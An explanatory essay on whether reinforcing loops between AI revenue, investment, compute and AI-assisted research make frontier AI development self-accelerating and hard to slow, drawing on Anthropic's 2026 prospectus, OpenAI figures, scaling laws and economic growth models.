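# Feedback loops between AI funding, capability and compute, and whether they make AI development hard to slow

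## What is the funding and compute loop?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers need expensive computing power, or compute, to build their models and run them for customers. Better models attract paying customers and investors, and developers spend much of the money on more compute and research, which they use to build even better models. Economists call this a feedback loop, a process whose outputs become its later inputs. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's version as a "flywheel" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

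The loop matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few people doubt that it exists there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-evident that an AI firm can afford more chips and data as its models improve and the firm grows. It is much harder to say how strong the effect is and what would happen if someone tried to interrupt it.

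### From money to a model and back

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example of the loop because it published a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion of that went on compute for developing models, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Some developers mainly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and they have to order early. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

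Researchers then use the compute to build a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and images. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The computation for one frontier training run cost about $500 million by early 2026, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Researchers also develop methods that get more out of each chip. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

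Selling the model brings in revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models rather than better salesmanship or a growing market. Investors also provide money, and the developer can then spend more on chips. Epoch AI finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown.

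A developer can use its compute in three ways:

- **Training** produces the model that the company will sell.
- **Experiments** are trial runs in which researchers test ideas for the next model.
- **Inference** is the running of a finished model, to answer a customer's request or to do work inside the company.

Serving customers earns Anthropic revenue now, but most of its compute spending goes to other uses. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware attributes $2.4 billion to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply, so when it uses chips for experiments, it gives up some sales now for a better model later.

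### Why more compute gives a better model

Developers can justify spending $500 million on a training run because the result is partly predictable. The classic evidence is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

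The loss fell along a smooth curve. When the researchers matched the model's size to the budget and had enough data, it followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used for training and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss is expensive. Doubling the compute lowers it by about 3.4 per cent. Lowering it by 10 per cent takes roughly eight times the compute, and lowering it by another 10 per cent takes roughly eight times that amount. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the top of the range they tested, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

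So each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the compute, and a developer that relies on scale alone must keep multiplying its budget too, unless chips get cheaper fast enough. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under the 2020 exponent, a fivefold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 8 per cent.

Later work kept the principle but changed the advice on how to use a growing compute budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of it into larger models, which led to models such as GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later concluded, from more than 400 further training runs, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The researchers tested this rule with a model named Chinchilla,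 which used as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers have since found further gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers.

A lower loss does not by itself make a model a useful product. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. For example, models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The scaling laws also cover only one link of the loop. They do not imply that customers will pay eight times as much for a model whose loss is a tenth lower.

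### Three loops that share one name

People may use "the AI feedback loop" to mean any of three things, and an argument about one often doesn't hold for the others.

The simplest loop runs on earned revenue. A developer sells access to its model, pays the cost of serving customers and puts what remains into the next model. Customers' willingness to pay limits how much it can invest. Anthropic could not have grown on revenue alone in 2025, when its revenue of about $4.5 billion covered less than half of its spending. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $11.6 billion and it reported its first operating profit, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

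Outside money filled the gap in 2025 through a loop of expectations. Investors pay now for revenue they expect later, so an impressive model can bring in funds before it has earned anything. A higher valuation also means that a company raises more from each share it sells. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time of the magazine's cover story in December 2025; selling one per cent at that price would raise $1.8 billion. Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described a stock-market listing at more than $1 trillion as possible. At $1 trillion, one per cent would raise $10 billion. Expectations can also collapse much faster than sales. Bengio and colleagues call the industry's largest investments "a bet on uncertain returns" and warn that companies may cut back sharply if the revenue fails to arrive.

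The two loops are hard to separate in practice because developers sign contracts based on revenue they do not have yet. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending.

Another loop, which needs no customers, comes from using AI to do AI research. A model helps its developer's staff write code, run experiments and find better training methods, which they use to build a better model that helps them more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that developers increasingly use AI systems in this way. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's own code, according to Mint's account of the prospectus, although the share of code that AI writes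 is a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress could speed up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. However, good ideas may get harder to find, and researchers still need chips to test them.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how the research loop could diverge from the revenue loop. A model might become very good at improving algorithms but hardly any better at the broad range of work that customers pay for. Research inside the company would then speed up while sales did not. A firm could also sell a great deal of a product that doesn't help its researchers. Research still depends on money, though, because it needs chips that someone has to pay for. Even in Anthropic's scenario of fully automated AI development, which The Decoder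 summarises, compute limits the pace.

Rivalry adds pressure to all three loops. A developer that fears falling behind will put more of its revenue into compute, ask investors for more, and hand research to its models sooner. In June 2026, Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead could prove fleeting, and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it closes the research loop, and that it will not slow down alone. The filing itself does not use this wording. One firm's spending also provokes another's, but this cycle does not itself produce money or better models. It changes how hard companies drive the loops that do. Rivalry can also weaken those loops when competitors undercut each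 other's prices and have less revenue to reinvest.

### Growth that feeds on itself

All three are reinforcing loops, in which an increase leads to a further increase. In a balancing loop, an increase triggers something that restrains it, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch the heating off. The chip market contains a balancing loop. If developers buy enough chips to raise the price, each further dollar buys less compute. A small buyer can ignore this effect, but the frontier developers are no longer small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used somewhat under half.

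A reinforcing loop does not necessarily produce runaway or even lasting growth. Suppose a hypothetical firm spends $80 million on compute and research, then reinvests all the resulting revenue in the next round. The table shows its spending, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions.

| | Each dollar returns $1.50 | Each dollar returns $0.50 | Each dollar returns $0.50, and investors add $80 million every round |
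|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Round 1 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Round 2 | 180 | 20 | 140 |
| Round 3 | 270 | 10 | 150 |

At $1.50 the firm more than triples its spending in three rounds. At 50 cents the loop still reinforces spending, since the original $80 million leads to a further $40 million, then $20 million, then $10 million, but the effect dies away. If investors put in a fresh $80 million each round, the weak firm's spending reaches $120 million after one round, the same as the strong firm's, but it never gets past $160 million. Somebody who sees a company's spending rise from $80 million to $120 million therefore cannot tell which kind of firm it is without knowing where the money came from.

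Even the strong firm grows at a constant rate of 50 per cent per round. Its growth rate would increase only if its return rose as it grew. Cunningham and colleagues give the exact condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent.

Two questions about the real loop remain open. The first is how strong it is, meaning whether AI developers earn back more than they put in or rely on investors to keep a weaker loop going. The second is whether the loop would make it hard to slow AI development deliberately, for the sake of safety. A high return does not settle the second question, because the firm that makes $1.50 on the dollar could stop after the second round and leave its $180 million in the bank. If it felt unable to stop, the reason would be its contracts, its investors or its rivals. The firm that makes 50 cents on the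 dollar has a weak loop, but it may still find stopping very hard if it has promised to pay for compute years in advance.

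## Can the loop speed up AI progress on its own?

The loop cannot yet speed up AI progress on its own, according to the best published estimate, but that estimate leaves out funding. Cunningham and eight other economists calculated how much AI models would need to help AI research for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. They estimate that models currently provide a little over half that much help. A loop of that strength can still more than double the growth that people and chips would produce by themselves.

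### How the model works

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in stages, starting from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The letter A stands for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable AI model with half the compute. Ȧ (A with a dot) is the amount that researchers' improvements add to A in a given period.

Past improvements affect how fast new ones arrive. Good methods may help researchers find better ones, or the easy discoveries may have gone. The elasticity ε(Ȧ,A) measures the balance: it is the percentage by which Ȧ changes when A is one per cent higher. Suppose that A grows by 20 per cent a year while the number of researchers stays fixed. By the time A has quadrupled, its growth rate depends on this elasticity:

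| ε(Ȧ,A) | Yearly improvement Ȧ, compared with the start | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as large | 10% |
| 1 | 4 times as large | 20% |
| 1.5 | 8 times as large | 40% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. At 1, it grows at a steady rate. Above 1, the growth rate rises over time, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries need more and more research to keep growing at the same pace.

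AI adds another route. Better algorithms raise the capabilities of models, C, which also depend on training compute, T. More capable models then help researchers find further algorithms. Suppose that one per cent more A gives two per cent more C, and that one per cent more C gives 0.2 per cent more Ȧ. One per cent more A then returns as 0.4 per cent more Ȧ, since 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Loop strength is a product for this reason: each link passes on a multiple of what it receives, and a link of zero anywhere breaks the whole chain. Adding this route to the direct effect of A gives the condition for acceleration:

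ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Many older technologies have had loops of this kind. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. Whether the AI loop can speed up progress on its own depends on the size of its combined effects.

Research also uses compute, and Cunningham and colleagues separate the compute for experiments (E) from the compute for inference (K), which here means running AI models as researchers. Training also needs data (D). Output (Y) can be a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. Better models raise Y, and a higher Y pays for more T, D, E and K.

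### The condition with money in it

An increase in capabilities can now come back by three routes.

| Route | How the increase returns | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better models help find better algorithms | ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |
| Training | Better models bring in money for training compute and data | ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
| Research compute | Better models bring in money for experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms | ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |

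Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three routes add up to more than one, even if no single route exceeds one alone. Dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A lower ε(Ȧ,A) makes the divisor larger, which weakens the two routes that run through research. The training route doesn't need better algorithms, because a firm can sell its model, use the revenue to buy chips, train a better model and sell that.

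Both money routes depend on ε(Y,C), the percentage by which output or revenue rises when capabilities rise by one per cent. If customers paid nothing extra for better models, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the research route would remain.

The condition rests on a strong assumption about spending. When Y is one per cent higher, the amounts of training compute, data, experimental compute and inference compute added each year must all be one per cent higher too. For a firm, this means that it always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, can get the chips and doesn't push up their price with its orders. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a growing firm that can afford more chips "without substantially altering factor prices". The frontier developers may already be too large to buy more chips without raising prices substantially.

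The assumption also excludes a firm that earns the money and decides not to spend it. The condition can therefore show whether growth would be self-reinforcing if everyone kept investing, but not whether anyone could stop investing.

### Where the 15 per cent and the 9 per cent come from

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the research route, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one measure of research effort, which splits the route into three links:

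return to research effort × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities

The return to research effort can be estimated from past growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, extra research has more than made up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have grown at roughly the same pace, and so get a return of 1.

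They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they find that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They then assume that a better algorithm raises the score exactly as much as the compute it saves would have.

That leaves the effect of capabilities on research effort, for which they have "almost no evidence", so they calculate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The result is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by about 15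 per cent.

The 9 per cent comes from a rougher calculation. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model do programming work itself. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points compounds to roughly a factor of four.

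Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster engineering raises research output less than proportionally because research needs more than labour. The score and the survey also come from different models.

Small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot. Dividing 9 by 15 gives the research route a strength of 0.6, or 0.56 with unrounded figures. The strength would be 0.28 if AI made staff only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. Changing only that input raises the strength to 1.18, which is above the threshold. Other inputs should probably change too, since research effort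 may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, but nobody outside the developers has the data to check.

Another of their formulas gives a partial cross-check. Some estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. For one point to raise total research effort by 15 per cent, at least half of all research spending would then have to go on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. This favours their conclusion that the loop is below the threshold, although the estimates date from 2023.

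Two of the researchers behind the calibration, writing for METR (2026), describe the whole exercise as "very loose" and a first draft. Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

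### What a loop of 0.6 does

Suppose that growth in staff and chips would, without any help from AI, raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent a year. With a loop strength of 0.6, the better models that result add another 6 points of growth. Those 6 points produce still better models, which add 3.6 points, then 2.2, and so on. The series adds up to 25 per cent a year:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25

The loop multiplies the growth that comes from outside it by 2.5, or by 2.3 with the unrounded strength of 0.56. The full effect takes time to build up, and the formula describes the steady path that growth settles on.

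If the numbers of people and chips stop growing, the initial 10 points disappear and the additions that depended on them fade. Algorithms keep improving for as long as the researchers keep working, but at a falling rate. Three-fifths of the growth came from the loop, but none of it could last without the outside inputs. The loop amplifies growth, but it would need a strength above one to produce self-sustaining acceleration.

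The difference affects how hard AI would be to slow down. Below one, the multiplier also amplifies reductions in the growth of outside inputs. If a government or a company halved that growth, from 10 per cent to 5, total growth would eventually fall from 25 per cent to 12.5. Above one, holding outside inputs steady would not be enough to slow AI down, and somebody would have to cut them or stop using AI for the research.

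The multiplier also rises steeply as the loop's strength approaches one, from 2.5 at 0.6 to 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A loop could therefore look explosive for years while still depending on new people and chips.

### How much the money would have to add

If the research route contributes 0.6, the two money routes would have to contribute the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating these routes to future work, but their figures allow a rough illustration.

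Training compute has the same effect on capabilities as algorithmic efficiency, an elasticity of 6.5. If we consider only the training route and ignore data, each ECI point would therefore have to bring a developer about 6 per cent more money (0.4 ÷ 6.5). The research-compute route lowers this threshold to about 4 per cent if compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and salaries for the rest.

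Those are not large numbers for an AI firm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took at most 19 months, and revenue that tripled every year would have grown by up to 11 per cent per point over that time. If better models caused all of this growth and the firm turned all of it into compute at constant prices, the sum would be well above one. If they caused a third of it, the sum would be just below one.

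The same calculation for a whole economy gives a result close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If capabilities rose by only 16 points in that period, the money routes would still add less than 0.01.

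The figure for firms could therefore decide the answer, but it is the less reliable of the two. Revenue can grow because a company hires more salespeople or takes customers from a rival. Taking customers from a rival strengthens one firm's loop and weakens another's, with little change for the industry. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Y could also stand for a developer's budget, which has come largely from investors' expectations rather than current sales.

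### Where investment comes from in other models

Other economists have tried to include the money, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put the claim into economic terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the simplest version of their argument, which leaves out investment, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. The outcome depends on a single number, which determines whether returns are decreasing or increasing. Growth slows towards zero if they are decreasing, while capability reaches infinity at a finite date if they are increasing.

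*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) finds a similar boundary for capital. In its equations, reinvestment produces runaway growth only if doubling the stock of capital more than doubles the rate at which it generates new capital, and only once the stock has passed a critical level.

Compute became central with Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of how quickly AI might take off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combined a compute-based account of AI with investment decisions made inside the model. Anyone can run the GATE simulation with their own assumptions. In it, spending on chips and research raises the stock of effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output is reinvested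 in AI.

In GATE, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to give a typical household the greatest value of consumption over time. It invests in AI only as far as future consumption justifies the cost. Building up compute quickly costs extra, which slows the loop. Users can choose to make investors uncertain about how much compute it will take to automate work, in which case investors revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to reduce investment. Because the planner has no competitors, GATE cannot show what happens when firms invest because they fear each other. Epoch AI leaves different market structures to later work.

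*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling the full loop. It models several research sectors that help one another, such as software and chip design, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, output grows towards infinity within six years.

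Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also give a more general threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for economists. They estimate that growth would become explosive if AI took over only 13 per cent of tasks across the economy, including research. At 8 per cent, steady growth would double. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. Near the threshold, though, explosive growth could take many decades to arrive. Anton Korinek, one of the four authors, now works at Anthropic's research institute but did this research before he joined.

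These results are much more dramatic than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6, but the two are compatible. Davidson and colleagues calculate what would follow if AI could do certain shares of the work, while Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much it helps now. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the economic loop, which contributes much of the effect in Davidson and colleagues' model. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of research on full automation, give a reason to take that loop seriously. They conclude that machines able to produce more machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automated research alone might not.

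### Bottlenecks

The 13 per cent threshold generously assumes that AI can substitute for workers well enough that the tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest. Otherwise, each additional AI worker would add less, and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI could overcome them if it took over new tasks fast enough. The remaining disagreement is about how fast automation would happen.

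Compute may be the tightest constraint on research. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a new algorithm helps only as far as the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. A discovery could then go unused until the developer had more chips, and the research loop could not move faster than funding for chips allowed. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because that is what developers were paying for. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for, and find, methods that work well in small runs.

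Another question is whether many mediocre researchers can replace a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI does per unit of compute. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

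An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that the limit currently applies. METR researchers set an AI agent to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers also compete. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

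Time also constrains the loop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether training each new system could slow it down. A frontier model takes weeks or months to train, so AI systems doing research may have to wait for a better version of themselves, however quickly they have ideas. Epoch AI makes the related point that some research steps have to follow one another, so even a thousand extra researchers could not do them all at once.

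The two METR researchers have considered most of these limits, including data, training compute and experiments. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading, but the evidence for such an acceleration is just as unsettled.

### Narrow progress and short spurts

If models got better at research but not at the work that customers pay for, the research route would be strong while ε(Y,C) stayed small, and the money routes would add little. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration like this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. They also think that narrow progress could spread to other work. For example, a model used to improve a test score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost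 everything.

Even the research route could be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent. If AI makes it free, the total falls by 50 per cent, and any further savings have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others.

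Even an acceleration that lasted only two years would leave AI far more capable than before, and regulators would have had little time to react.

### Is the loop getting stronger?

The 9 per cent is an average over the period since February 2025, and the figure for the newest models may well be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of little use for research. Their conclusion that the loop is below the threshold therefore applies to the recent past, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

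Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, which had commissioned it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's test scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with development, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so outsiders have good reason to want that evidence.

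Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

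However, the pace of progress can double without a loop strength above one. If it went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, it would have been 1.2 without AI. AI then multiplied the pace by about 1.7, as a loop of strength 0.4 would on a steady path. Such a loop would keep the pace at that higher level for as long as the supply of people and chips kept growing as before. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if the pace doubles again without faster growth in either, and one year of data is too little to tell whether it will.

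## Do better models earn the money that buys more compute?

Anthropic now earns more from its customers than it spends on compute, and its published accounts are good evidence for this. It is harder to establish how much of that revenue comes from having better models. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the feedback loop but has published much less information that could be used to check it.

### OpenAI's two curves

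Friar bases OpenAI's claim on three years of figures. She measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Year | Compute | Run rate | Run rate per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

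Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster with more compute. Revenue and compute do match closely, but any two quantities that triple every year will match, even if they are unrelated. Three pairs of yearly figures also can't show which rose first.

A shortage of compute may have held back revenue, as Friar believes. Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve one million subscribers, but 1.5 million people want to subscribe. It has to turn people away or slow the service for everyone. If it adds 50% more chips, its revenue rises by 50%, even though the model is no better.

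Revenue may also have driven compute. A developer with rising sales might order one GW for every $10 billion it expects to earn, which would produce the same table. This developer could run short of capacity too, if customers arrived faster than chips. Its revenue would then rise first, as it raised prices or moved chips from research to serving customers, and its compute would catch up months later. It is also possible that neither caused the other, and that an impressive new model attracted both customers and investors, increasing sales and chip orders at the same time.

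To separate these explanations, we would need sales figures from before and after a change in capacity that had nothing to do with demand, such as a data centre opening months late. Friar gives no such example. She writes that capacity sometimes leads usage and usage sometimes leads capacity, and that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears. This describes causes running in both directions, as a loop requires. But her claim about what more compute would have done remains the opinion of an executive whose job includes raising money for compute.

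A chip shortage also makes it harder to see what a better model is worth. If every chip is in use and prices stay the same, a better model increases demand but hardly increases sales.

OpenAI's revenue also covered only 38 per cent of its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, takes these figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

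### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 and its November amendments allow a better test because they contain quarterly results. These figures deserve more trust than a blog post, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on its accuracy, and the latest interim results are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

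Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Its compute costs rose less than fourfold, so they fell from 201 per cent of revenue to 55 per cent, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The table shows the change by quarter, in billions of dollars except in the last column. The figures come from Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times (2026) and the research firm Sacra. Compute costs before the third quarter of 2026 are calculated from the published ratios and half-year totals.

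| Quarter | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.39 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold in five quarters, then fell by about a sixth in the next. OpenAI's revenue per GW barely moved in two years. The two measures differ, but Anthropic's figures alone show that a developer's revenue need not change in proportion to its compute.

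Some of Anthropic's improvement comes from timing. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill for each quarter is largely fixed in advance. When demand surged in early 2026, revenue rose faster than the bill could. The ratio would have gone up even if Anthropic had become no better at using its chips. Timing can also lower the ratio, and Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

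The cost of serving customers is more informative. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on it in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic therefore earned about $1.14 in revenue per dollar of serving cost in the first period and $6.84 in the second. The fourteenfold rise in revenue equals a 2.3-fold rise in serving costs multiplied by a sixfold rise in revenue per dollar of those costs. Friar's explanation, that a company sells more because it has more chips, could account for the rise in serving costs but not for the rise in revenue per dollar.

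Better models could have produced the sixfold gain in two ways. Customers may pay more for a better model's output, or the model may help engineers to serve it more cheaply. Anthropic makes the second claim, according to Hindustan Times. Friar (2026) writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped to improve the company's serving software and cut serving costs by 20 per cent. With that saving, the same budget pays for a quarter more work. A sixfold gain would take about eight such savings in a row, so if Anthropic's gains were of similar size, it needed many of them or another source of gains.

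The published totals don't separate the effect of better models from other possible causes, such as lower chip costs for the same work, fewer idle chips, and customers moving to more expensive products.

### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

One company lost $80.7 billion in six months, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of whether the company can buy compute out of its earnings.

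Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for shares now worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. Accounting rules make the company record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's rising valuation has added to its reported losses in this way every year, with charges growing from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

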